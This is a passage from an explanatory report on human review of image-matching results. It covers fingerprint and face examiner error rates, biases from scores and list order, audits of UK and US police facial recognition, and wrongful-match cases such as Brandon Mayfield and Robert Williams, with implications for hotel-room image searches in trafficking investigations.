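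A second task gave participants biographical details about the candidates. One candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and one had served in the Coast Guard. Of the participants who chose someone, 51% picked the man with the convictions, 26% the man who had been in prison, and 23% the Coast Guard veteran. About a quarter therefore chose a man who could not have been there, which suggests that many participants did not read carefully. Most also did badly on a later test of what they had seen. The two tasks also used faces of different races, so the study cannot show that biographical details influence people more than numbers do.

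The more basic finding may be that 74% of participants in the first task and 57% in the second picked an innocent person, although the three candidates did not look much like the robber and participants could have answered "none of them".

Professionals are susceptible too. Stewart and Kukucka describe a 2006 study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. They also describe a 2012 experiment in which Dror and colleagues randomised the order of automated fingerprint search results before examiners saw them. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one.

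It is unclear why position changed decisions in that study when scores did not in the other. One possible reason is that the examiners were professionals and the participants in 2025 were not. Position may also be harder to resist than a score, because it determines what a reviewer looks at first and for how long.

A hotel analyst may know that police have made trafficking arrests at one of the candidate hotels. The arrests are a legitimate reason to investigate that hotel, but they are irrelevant to whether two lamps are the same. If knowing about the arrests makes the lamps look more alike to the analyst, a detective who treats the arrests and the visual match as separate evidence will count the arrests twice.

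### Error rates of fingerprint examiners

The FBI's laboratory commissioned the first large test of fingerprint examiners because the FBI had wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield after the 2004 Madrid bombing. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (2011) reports the results. The 169 participants had a median of ten years' experience, and each compared about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744 pairs. The non-matching pairs were difficult ones from searches of a database of 58 million people. Ulery and colleagues later retested 72 of the examiners.

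The examiners declared a false match in 6 of 4,083 non-matching comparisons, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of matching comparisons, the false-negative rate. Most examiners (85%) made at least one such error, although 65% of participants said they were not aware of ever having made one in their work since training.

A similar test of 226 examiners on palm prints found a false match rate of 0.7% and a missed match rate of 9.5%, according to the *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019–2022*. Examiners in all these tests strongly preferred missing a match to making a false one. The facial examiners in the passport study were also better at avoiding wrong picks, but were far less careful.

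*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin and colleagues, 2025) used prints from a newer FBI database. The database held prints from 1.28 billion fingers when the researchers chose the pairs, up from 580 million in the earlier study, according to Noblis' *Latent Print Black Box Study 2022* (2022). Each examiner was assigned 20 matching and 80 non-matching pairs and did not know the proportion. The table shows their answers.

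| Answer | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Not a match | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print unusable | 15.8% | 17.2% |

The 0.2% false-positive rate is a share of all answers on non-matching pairs, including those where the examiner declined to decide. Among definite answers only, the rate is 0.2/(0.2 + 69.8), or roughly 0.3%. Either way, an examiner who answered "inconclusive" on every difficult pair could have a very low false-positive rate and be little help to an investigator. In this study, examiners failed to identify more than a third of the matching pairs, but the researchers would not count most of these failures as errors.

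The chance that a reported match is wrong also differs from the false-positive rate. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) gives totals of 2,830 answers on matching pairs and 11,394 on non-matching pairs. That works out to about 1,770 correct matches and 23 false ones, so about 1.3% of the reported matches were wrong. This is several times the false-positive rate because most of the pairs did not match.

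One participant made most of those false matches. If that person made 12 of the 23, they wrongly matched 15% of their 80 non-matching pairs, while the rate for everyone else was about 0.1%. Errors might cluster like this because one examiner is less skilled, needs less resemblance to declare a match, or takes the test less seriously. A court or police force would therefore need to know the record of the person who made the comparison.

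Errors also cluster in certain images. In the 2011 study, the six false matches involved five crime-scene prints. Four of these prints came from galvanised metal, which often left the ridges light instead of dark, though only 18% of the crime-scene prints in non-matching pairs came from that surface. If errors cluster the same way in hotel images, two analysts would tend to fail on the same standard chain room.

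Examiners in 2011 could also answer "inconclusive with corresponding features". They did so in 6.2% of comparisons, and 80.6% of those pairs matched, compared with 99.8% of the pairs they called matches. Such an answer could be useful as a lead, but 80.6% is weaker evidence than it sounds because 70% of the pairs in the pool (520 of 744) matched.

These examiners knew they were taking a test, which may have made them more careful than usual. They also worked without the second checks that many laboratories use. The rates could therefore be lower or higher than those in casework.

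A smaller study had fingerprint examiners run the search themselves. CSAFE (2025), a US forensic statistics centre, reports that the examiners made no false matches and missed only two matches when the software returned the right print. But they concluded that 41% of the test prints had no match in the database, which contained every source. Nearly all of those failures must have come from searches that did not return the right print. The main limit was therefore the software, whereas for passport photographs it was the people. Hotel searches are probably also limited mainly by the software, so an analyst who finds nothing should report that the search found no match, not that the hotel is missing from the database.

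### Which remedies work

The evidence for training is mixed. Facial examiners do better than other staff, but White and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to training, practice with colleagues or natural ability. They also note that some recommended methods do not improve accuracy. Stewart and Kukucka call the benefits of training small and inconsistent. Telling people after each comparison whether they were right has helped in several studies. However, the students in Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment got this feedback while the machine made no mistakes, and they later caught fewer wrong labels than the students who had tried to ignore the machine's labels. Training should therefore include cases where the machine is wrong.

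Selecting skilled people looks more promising, since scores in the passport office ranged from 20% to 85% and years of service did not predict them. An office could test its staff on realistic lists and assign the work to those who score highest. However, in their first experiment, Carragher and Hancock found no sign that people who were better at matching faces made better use of the software's output. Selection may therefore improve reviewers' unaided accuracy without helping them judge when to overrule the software.

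Agencies could also hide the software's scores and verdicts, but this can make reviewers less accurate when the software is good. In the experiments with accurate machines, people were 7 to 10 points more accurate with the verdict than without it. It may be better to delay the information. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the reviewer record a decision first, then see the score and document any change. The first decision stays independent, and anyone who reads the file later can see how the reviewer changed it after seeing the score.

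Shuffling the list removes the effect of position, but it does not make people good at the task. The passport study shuffled its lists, and most groups got more than half of them wrong. Shuffling a long list also makes reviewers who stop early more likely to miss the right match. On the medium-masked Hotels-50K queries, the right hotel was in the first 10 results for 141 of every 1,000 searches and in the first 100 for 299. Over 1,000 searches, an analyst who tires and stops after 20 candidates would see at least 141 right hotels in ranked order, but only about 60 if the first 100 results were fully shuffled. Shuffling each block of ten separately, starting with the top ten, would keep most of the benefit of the ranking.

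Blind verification is the best-supported check on a finished decision. In both the 2011 and the 2025 fingerprint studies, no second examiner repeated a false match. Blind verification also catches many wrong exclusions. The 2011 study estimated that two examiners would both wrongly exclude 0.85% of matching pairs, compared with 7.5% for a single examiner.

None of these studies tested second examiners who knew the first examiner's answer, but the experiment by Howard and colleagues comes close. Volunteers' rate of false matches was about 8 percentage points higher when they read that another person had judged two faces to be the same than when they read that the person had judged them to be different. Requiring two reviewers may therefore achieve little if the second one gets a file marked "match". Removing the mark is not enough if the office sends only matches for checking, since the second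 reviewer can then guess the first one's answer. The 2011 study recommends sending cases with a mixture of conclusions.

Averaging several people's independent judgements can also improve accuracy. In face-matching studies that Carragher and Hancock cite, the averaged judgements of many people were more accurate than those of the best individuals. Discussion is less effective. Howard and colleagues describe a study in which pairs who worked together did no better than their more accurate member, or did worse than predicted if their errors were independent. Analysts should therefore write down their ratings before discussing them.

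Stewart and Kukucka also propose adding candidates known to be wrong, such as people who died before the crime. If a reviewer picks one, the error can be detected, which is not possible with a normal candidate list. For hotels, an agency could add look-alike rooms from a hotel that closed before the photograph was taken.

### What carries over to rooms

All of these experiments used faces or prints, so their error rates do not apply to hotel rooms. The biases are more likely to carry over. Knowledge of irrelevant case details has distorted judgements in fields as different as toxicology and bloodstain analysis, and analysts who compare images of hotel rooms seem likely to be swayed too, whether by a verdict, a colleague's opinion or the order of a list.

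People's accuracy with hotel rooms is harder to predict. Humans have brain pathways specialised for faces but nothing comparable for hotel rooms, which suggests that rooms should be harder. But that skill mainly helps with familiar faces, and the experiments above used strangers. Familiarity may matter for rooms too. The St. Louis meeting planners who could name hotels in advertisements had seen hundreds of them, and an analyst who knows a chain well would know which lamps and carpets are standard.

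The contents of a room are easy to list. An analyst can count the lights over a mirror, note which side of the basin the socket is on and check how the tiles meet the bath. A second analyst can then confirm or dispute each item, which is harder to do with a general impression that two faces look alike. The list should also include the differences and note which matching items the hotel chain buys in bulk.

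The main danger in borrowing methods from face and fingerprint comparison is how they treat differences between images. Facial examiners seem to avoid wrong picks by noticing differences that others miss. But rooms in the same hotel can clearly differ, so an analyst trained to reject matches for such differences would throw out many of the right hotels along with the wrong ones. Before rejecting a hotel, the analyst needs to ask whether the difference could exist between two of its rooms, or in the same room before and after a renovation.

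## Audits, inspections and interviews where matching is in use

Audits, inspections and interviews provide evidence about how people check matches in real investigations. In laboratory studies, volunteers know they are being studied, and nobody is arrested because of their answers. Most of the evidence from real investigations is about police searches for faces, and very little is about images of hotel rooms.

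### Hotel searches

There appears to be no published error rate for hotel matching in real investigations. The public record consists mostly of successes, because there is no rescue to describe when a search fails. Both of the searches that Snow described to Congress produced a useful lead, but the overall success rate could still be almost anything.

NCMEC could probably work out an error rate, because its analysts run all the searches. Police sometimes learn which hotel a photograph shows from another source, such as the victim's account or a booking record. An analyst could then look up where that hotel ranked in the original search. If it ranked 12th and the original analyst passed over it, the error was the analyst's. If it ranked 4,000th, the error was the software's, and if TraffickCam had no pictures of the hotel, neither could have found it. Even fifty such cases would be useful,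 although they would be skewed towards cases that the police solved. Reviewing old cases would also be an easy way to begin the test of the whole process that Stylianou and colleagues called for.

Deeb-Swihart, Endert and Bruckman interviewed sixteen law enforcement officers who work to rescue trafficking victims, and advised designers to use algorithms that people can interpret. The officers relied on online information, such as sex advertisements, at every stage of an investigation. Traffickers often move victims between jurisdictions, and the officers found it hard to work across agencies. This probably makes hotel searches harder to evaluate too, because NCMEC may never hear whether a match was right if the advertisement appears in one state and the matching hotel is in another.

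Interviews are useful for learning what investigators need, but they are a poor way to measure errors because people can only report the mistakes they know about. In the 2011 fingerprint study, most examiners made at least one error in the test, but most did not know of any they had made at work.

### A test of Britain's police database

All police forces in England and Wales use retrospective facial recognition, which searches a database for a face after an event. According to *Police use of facial recognition*, a government guide, investigators send their image to an operator trained in the software, who compares it with custody photographs in the Police National Database. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, adds that the operator verifies the matches and passes them to the investigating officers. The operator's role is therefore like that of the NCMEC analyst, and the investigator,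 like a police force that receives a hotel lead, has to find corroboration.

NPL tested the database's face-matching algorithm and measured how often a search for someone not in the database still returned a candidate. At one setting, this happened in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, accepted that the software had produced more incorrect matches for Black and Asian people on certain settings.

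The police answered that people would catch these mistakes. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the official summary of the test, expresses confidence that "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public from the identified bias".

The table uses the earlier calculation to estimate how much protection a human check might give. It assumes 10,000 searches in each group, all for people who are not in the database. It also assumes that the operator accepts a wrong face from 20% of the returned lists, as in the hotel example, or from 55%, as people did in the passport study.

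| Group | Searches that return a wrong candidate | Wrong acceptances at 20% | Wrong acceptances at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Asian | 400 | 80 | 220 |
| Black | 550 | 110 | 303 |

The check removes many errors but does not change the gap between the groups. Black people are still more than 130 times as likely as white people to be wrongly accepted. To close the gap, operators would have to be far better at rejecting wrong candidates who are Black than those who are white. That seems unlikely, since most studies find that people do worse with faces from other ethnic groups, and many operators are presumably white.

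A higher threshold would be a more direct remedy. In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey reported that forces successfully lobbied against a more accurate version of the system because it produced fewer potential suspects. That version used a higher threshold, which cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The forces' complaint was reasonable, since some of the lost candidates were surely the right people, but nobody could say how many without knowing how often the candidates had been right before the change.

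Replacing the algorithm may help, but even very good algorithms have different error rates for different groups. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) cites an FAS finding that the best-performing system as of March 2025 had a false-positive rate 358 times as high for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Both rates could still be low, so the ratio does not show how many innocent people a search would bring up.

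The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Even with regular contact, a regulator can evidently miss a large error in the software if nobody tells it the test results.

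### The inspection of retrospective searches

After the NPL test, the Home Office asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine how forces use the software. The National Police Chiefs' Council supported the request. The inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026, are the best available evidence on whether the human safeguards work as the police described.

According to CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% of them returned at least one possible match. That is about 800 searches a day, and operators had possible matches to judge in about 215,600 searches over the year. The 74% doesn't measure accuracy, because a force could raise it by lowering the match threshold, and most of the extra candidates would be wrong.

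Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on the *Guardian*'s coverage, quotes the inspectors' main findings. Some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some did not always make enough enquiries to corroborate a possible match before acting on it. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action.

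These failures mostly happened after the operator had finished the comparison. An operator can compare two faces carefully and report a possible match, and the investigator can then read it as an identification. Better training in face comparison would not prevent this. The same could happen with a hotel lead, because the detective who receives it may never have used image-matching software.

"Some investigators" and "a small number of cases" are too vague to give an error rate. With this many searches, even a rare failure can affect many people. If officers took unjustified action after one in every thousand searches that returned a candidate, there would be about 216 such cases a year.

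Inspectors also found problems that arise before anyone compares faces. Some users uploaded images that were blurred or contained several faces, which made the results less reliable. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. This is a privacy problem, and it also makes false matches slightly more likely in every search, because each extra photograph is another possible look-alike.

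Police also did not always log their use of the software, according to CaraComp, so a person could become a suspect with no record of why. Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch made the same complaint and called it "alarming" that officers were treating the results as evidence. Pete Fussey, a criminologist at the University of Southampton who used to advise the police on facial recognition, said that some investigators had accepted the computer's suggestions without questioning them.

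Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, replied that the police remained committed to "ethical, proportionate and responsible use". He was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities". In the reply that Bot Mutiny quotes, he did not dispute the findings about investigators. Kathryn Stone, the inspector who spoke for the report, wanted clearer law and stronger national standards. The government had announced the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) a week earlier.

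Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* describes an earlier report in which the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches and to run one before closing any investigation with a suitable image. Forces had made more than 250,000 searches in 2024. Routine searching will solve some extra crimes, but it probably also brings in weaker images and more offenders who are not in the database. A smaller share of accepted matches would then be correct, even if operators worked as carefully as before.

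### Data protection audits

The ICO has audited whether police forces using facial recognition handle personal data lawfully, which includes their policies, training, records and oversight. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* covers the ICO's August 2026 report, which followed audits of five forces. The audits led to 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Keaney said that there was some good practice but that "significant improvements are still needed", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*.

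Compliance was better for live facial recognition, which scans a crowd, than for retrospective searches. One likely reason is that a live deployment is a public event, with a van, a watchlist and a commanding officer, and it attracts protesters and journalists. Hardly anyone outside the force sees a retrospective search, which is a routine office task, or a hotel search.

The Essex Police audit shows that a good rating may reveal little about accuracy. The force had paused its live facial recognition system before the auditors arrived because it had identified possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reported that academics had found the cameras significantly more likely to identify Black people than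 people from other ethnic groups. The ICO still rated Essex "reasonable" for live use and "high" for retrospective use, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

The auditors' "reasonable" rating applied to data protection, not to the system's accuracy. They found that the force had passed the risks up to senior staff and monitored them. Finding a problem and switching off the cameras is consistent with the rating, because good oversight should lead to that.

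It can also be hard for outsiders to learn what auditors found. Computer Weekly pointed out that after a 2025 audit of South Wales Police and Gwent Police, the ICO's executive summary gave each recommendation's priority and whether it concerned live or retrospective use, but no specifics. The police welcomed the audit as independent assurance. They added that the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest in South Wales and had produced no false alerts for several years. The audit covered data protection, so it neither confirms nor refutes those claims.

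The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the use of retrospective facial search technologies* covered searches of both the Police National Database and the Child Abuse Image Database, which holds images from abuse investigations. According to Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*, the reviewers asked Police Scotland to write a specific policy for these searches, assess what training its staff needed and explain the technology's value to the public. They also asked it to collect better data on how effective the searches were, which would be needed to work out how often matches had been right.

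### Police records in the United States

In January 2025, the *Washington Post* looked at what officers did with their matches in 23 police departments that had detailed records of their face searches. Fifteen of these departments, in 12 states, had arrested people the software identified without having any independent evidence that linked them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own rules.

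The 65% figure is the share of departments that made at least one arrest without corroboration, not the share of arrests that lacked it. The 23 departments were also not a random sample. Most American departments do not have to disclose their use of facial recognition, and few keep detailed records. Departments without records could be doing better or worse than these 23, but a department that does not record its searches seems unlikely to be unusually strict about checking the results.

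The *Post*'s method has an advantage over an audit of policies, since detectives can ignore even an excellent written rule. But an arrest made without corroboration may still be of the right person. The reporters measured how often departments skipped the check, and estimating how many mistakes it would have caught would require knowing the outcome of each case.

CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that police in New York ran about 26,000 face searches with gaps in oversight. Its headline describes the searches as "unchecked", a much stronger claim. A gap in oversight may mean that a supervisor did not review a search, or that nobody kept the paperwork, even though a trained examiner compared the faces. The figure is therefore not a count of unverified matches, let alone wrong ones.

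### When a recorded check says little about accuracy

Audits can establish whether checks happen, but they rarely establish whether the checks catch errors. A force can complete every check and still miss many wrong matches. For example, two forces might each review 1,000 candidate lists on which every face is wrong. Operators at both forces examine every list and sign the form, but one force rejects all the candidates on 900 lists and the other on only 500. An auditor who reads the forms would find full compliance at both forces, although the second passes on five times as many innocent people.

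Auditors could tell the forces apart if they added lists with known answers to the operators' normal work, as airport security managers do when they send a fake weapon through the scanner. Blind verification of a sample of old cases would be cheaper, but it would miss errors that both examiners make.

An even simpler figure would be how often operators reject everything the software returns. Of the 215,600 British searches with a possible match, operators might have forwarded at least one match in 40% or in 95%. A very high forwarding rate would be a reason to look closer, though not proof of careless checking, since good software with a high threshold would also give operators little to reject.

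Police bodies do not always have evidence that a practice works before they share it. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards in England and Wales, lists a scheme in which Cheshire officers run face searches from the force's crime management system. The College's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) gives the scheme's stage of practice as "Untested". The same label would fit many of the human checks in this field.

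Poor records are still a serious finding. If a force did not save the candidate list or record who reviewed it, nobody can measure anything afterward.

### Live alerts

Police have much better data on errors in live facial recognition, where cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. Officers nearby can stop a person and ask who they are, so they usually discover a mistake within minutes.

In the year to September 2025, London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces and received 2,077 alerts. It counted 10 of them as false and the rest as correct. Eight of the ten false alerts were for Black people. That proportion is worrying, but ten cases are too few to measure a difference between racial groups precisely.

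The force later ran a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* reports that the police announced "just one false alert" from almost half a million faces but did not release the full evaluation. In Western Australia, police scanned 1,380,882 faces over five months, made 122 arrests and counted nine incorrect alerts, according to Bot Mutiny. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that London's rail police also had a false match.

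| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 2024–25 | Over 3 million | 10 | Over 300,000 |
| Croydon pilot | Almost 500,000 | 1 | Almost 500,000 |
| London rail trial | Over 500,000 | 1 | Over 500,000 |
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 9 | About 153,000 |

The differences may partly be due to chance. At Western Australia's rate, half a million faces would produce about three false alerts on average, but would produce one or none about a sixth of the time.

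Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the Western Australian police calculated their error rate, which depends heavily on whether errors are counted per face or per alert. Nine errors among 1,380,882 faces is 0.0007%. If each of the 122 arrests followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 131 alerts, and up to 6.9% of them were wrong. London's ten errors are 0.0003% of faces but 0.5% of alerts. The rate per face matters to someone deciding whether to walk past the camera, but an officer who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert, because nearly all the people counted in the rate per face never triggered one.

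A low false-alert rate also does not make a system useful, since a camera that never raised an alert would have no false ones. The rail trial had one of the lowest rates in the table, but it cost £320,000 and did not lead directly to any arrests.

These figures also don't count missed matches, since nobody stops a wanted person whom the camera fails to recognise. Researchers can measure misses only in a test where they know who is on the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* reports that in tests at one threshold, the Essex system recognised 94% of the Black men on the watchlist and 86% of the white men, a difference that was not statistically significant.

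The Essex tests also help to explain why live figures, such as London's 99.5%, would be a bad guide to the reliability of a retrospective match. The false-positive rate was one in 57,000 with 1,800 images on the watchlist, and ten times as high, one in 5,700, with 18,000 images. The Police National Database has about 19 million custody photographs, over a thousand times as many as the longer watchlist. If errors kept rising in proportion to the number of images, and the threshold stayed the same, about one search in six for a person who was not in the database would return at least one wrong face. This is only a rough extrapolation, because the database uses different software and forces can choose a different threshold.

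Hotel searches, like retrospective ones, compare a poor image with a very large database, and the result goes to someone who was not there when the photograph was taken. Mistakes can also take longer to discover than they do with a live camera. Wilding and Booth reported in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Thames Valley Police held a man for almost ten hours over a burglary in a city he had never visited.

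Police who visit a hotel could, however, find out whether a match was right almost as quickly as officers beside a live camera. They could photograph the rooms and send the pictures to the analyst to compare with the original evidence. If the hotel had not renovated since, this would often be enough to confirm or rule out the match. After a few hundred visits, NCMEC would have an error rate for its matches, which nobody has published.

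## Case reports of right and wrong matches

NCMEC analysts once used TraffickCam to investigate a live-streamed assault on a child in a hotel room. They ran a screenshot through the search and found the hotel, and the police went there and rescued the child.

The story comes from an interview with Stylianou. The hotel, the date and the police force are not public, nor is where the hotel ranked on the candidate list or whether the analysts already knew the city. The software contributed most to the match if it ranked the hotel first in a worldwide search, but the analysts deserve more of the credit if they found it in 40th place among the hotels of one city.

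When an assault is being streamed live, the police are justified in acting on a weaker match than usual. If three hotels look plausible, they can send officers to all three, because the chance of stopping the assault matters much more than a visit to the wrong hotel.

News reports and court filings appear to contain no case of police acting on a wrong hotel match. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because officers who go to the wrong hotel may ask a few questions at the desk and leave, and the staff may never learn that an image search prompted the visit. A wrong face or fingerprint match can put someone in jail, and that person has a strong reason to find out what happened and sue. The detailed accounts of failure are therefore about face and fingerprint matches.

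### Brandon Mayfield and the Madrid fingerprint

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent a digital image of it to other countries. In May the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, because its laboratory had wrongly concluded that the print was his. The print came from an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. The fullest account of the mistake is the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006).

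Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven features on the print and searched databases that covered more than 47 million people. One search returned 20 candidates, with Mayfield fourth. Daoud was not in the database, so the correct answer was to reject all 20. Instead, Green decided Mayfield matched and stopped comparing the print with the others on that list. Several other people then had a chance to catch the error.

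| Who looked | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The candidate's FBI number and which finger it was, but no name | Declared a match |
| His unit chief | Green thought he had a match | Noticed differences but accepted Green's explanations |
| Second examiner | Another examiner had already identified the print | Confirmed the match and left no record of his reasons |
| Two colleagues, informally | At least one knew that Green had made an identification | Noticed differences but did not finish a full comparison |
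| Another unit chief | The written report | Checked the format and required contents |
| Expert appointed by the court | The FBI's conclusion | Agreed with the FBI |

The two men's prints were unusually similar. Green marked 15 features that the bag print and Mayfield's print seemed to share, and FBI examiners later used ten of the same features to identify Daoud. The other five were not on Daoud's finger. The inspector general concluded that Green had begun to read features from Mayfield's clear print into blurred parts of the bag print.

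Green's notes support this. After seeing Mayfield's print, he changed the type or position of five of the seven features he had marked for the search. Four of those five had been right the first time. Because he had marked the features before the search, the inspector general could see that the changes all favoured the match.

The examiners also explained away differences. The upper left part of the bag print did not fit Mayfield's finger at all, and the unit chief said this had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Green attributed that part to a separate touch, although the ridges ran continuously across the gap. Under the laboratory's rules, a single difference without a valid explanation ruled out a match. The inspector general found that the explanations for the other differences were individually plausible but that the match needed too many of them. As a hypothetical example, if a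 match depends on four independent explanations, each with an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

It is less clear that the second examiner erred because he knew the first one's answer. The inspector general did not find compelling evidence of this, partly because the court's expert reached the same conclusion without any pressure to support a colleague. However, that expert also knew the FBI's conclusion, so his agreement does not show that a blind check would have failed. The second examiner declined to be interviewed. His unit chief had not had to settle any disagreements between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, in thousands of identifications, which suggests that the check rarely stopped an identification.

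The FBI also had evidence against the match from outside the laboratory. On the day it began investigating Mayfield, it found no sign that he had recently travelled abroad, and it never found anything else linking him to the attacks. On 13 April, it learned that the Spanish police laboratory had compared the prints and got a negative result. Two days later, before asking for the Spanish examiners' reasons, the FBI laboratory replied that it was "absolutely confident".

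Green and his colleagues did not know Mayfield's religion when they made the match. By April they knew that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a custody case. The unit chief admitted that the examiners might have reconsidered the match more sceptically if it had pointed to someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertisements. Investigators had looked into Mayfield because of the match, and what they found made the examiners less willing to doubt it.

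The FBI held Mayfield for 14 days and later apologised to him and his family, according to a follow-up report by the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General. The FBI at first blamed the mistake on the quality of the Spanish image. The inspector general rejected that explanation because the image had enough detail for the examiners to avoid the mistake.

### Robert Williams and the witness who saw only the video

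In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop more than a year earlier. Michigan's state police had searched a still from the shop's security video against a database that included driving licences. The search returned his old licence photograph. The *New York Times* reported in June 2020 that the resulting document carried a prominent warning that it was an investigative lead and not a positive identification.

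Detectives then put Williams's photograph in a line-up with five others and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him. She had not been in the shop during the theft and had seen only the video, so she was repeating the software's comparison of a poor image of the thief with Williams's licence photograph, rather than identifying the thief from memory.

Even a real eyewitness's identification is weaker evidence than usual when a face search produced the candidate. The American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for a man in Florida, explains why. The software picks the candidate because he looks like the culprit, and the police then choose the other people in the line-up because they look like the candidate. So an innocent candidate will probably still look more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up.

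The earlier likelihood-ratio calculation can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose that a witness picks the real culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If the suspect is an ordinary innocent person, the witness still picks someone 60% of the time but chooses at random among the six, so the suspect's chance is 10%. A pick therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the software chose the innocent suspect for his resemblance to the culprit, the witness might pick him 45% of the time, which reduces the multiplier to 0.6/0.45 = 1.33. Starting from even odds, a pick would raise the probability of guilt to 86% in the ordinary line-up but only to 57% in the one built on a face search. These percentages are invented, but the effect will be large whenever the software is good at finding look-alikes.

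Detroit police held Williams for about 30 hours. During his interview he held the still beside his own face, and a detective said the computer must have got it wrong. The police chief later blamed sloppy detective work. According to Biometric Update, the city settled Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 in 2024.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

The Florida complaint describes a similar line-up. The details below are the plaintiff's allegations, except where the police have confirmed them.

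In November 2023, a man tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. An officer used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. The ACLU believes the police searched with these photographs instead of a copy of the video, which would have been sharper. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

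A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran the search and emailed the result to the investigating officer, Scott O'Connell. O'Connell's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Such a score is not a probability. According to the complaint, the sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many other candidates the search returned or what they scored, and O'Connell apparently did not ask. If the next five faces had scored 92%, the result would have done little to distinguish Dillon from them.

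O'Connell called Dillon the same day. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell answered that he was convinced Dillon was the man in the footage. O'Connell could have checked the footage for a scar, although the image may have been too poor to show one.

The restaurant manager then picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100%" sure. She had been working that night but was busy and did not hear most of what the man said to the girl. She recognised the man as a regular customer, which suggests her memory of his face was reliable but makes it doubtful that he was Dillon, who would have had to drive over 300 miles for each visit. The police used the manager's identification and left out the information that made it implausible.

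O'Connell also requested licence-plate records. Cameras in the county had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident or the day either side. This is weaker evidence, since cameras miss cars and Dillon could have travelled some other way. But O'Connell thought the records worth requesting, and he would presumably have reported a sighting. His warrant application mentioned the 93% and the line-up but not the plate records, the phone call, the distance or the manager's description of the man as a regular. A judge signed the warrant in August 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

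Jacksonville Beach police already had a written policy that face-search results were "strictly investigative leads", but it did not specify how officers had to corroborate them.

The police dispute that the search alone led to the arrest. According to Biometric Update, they said two witnesses picked Dillon's photograph, but the complaint describes only one, the manager. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would probably throw out of his office anyone who offered a face-search hit as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. O'Connell did offer more than the hit, so this objection does not settle the matter, but the problem was that the line-up depended on the hit.

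### Two more arrests in Jacksonville

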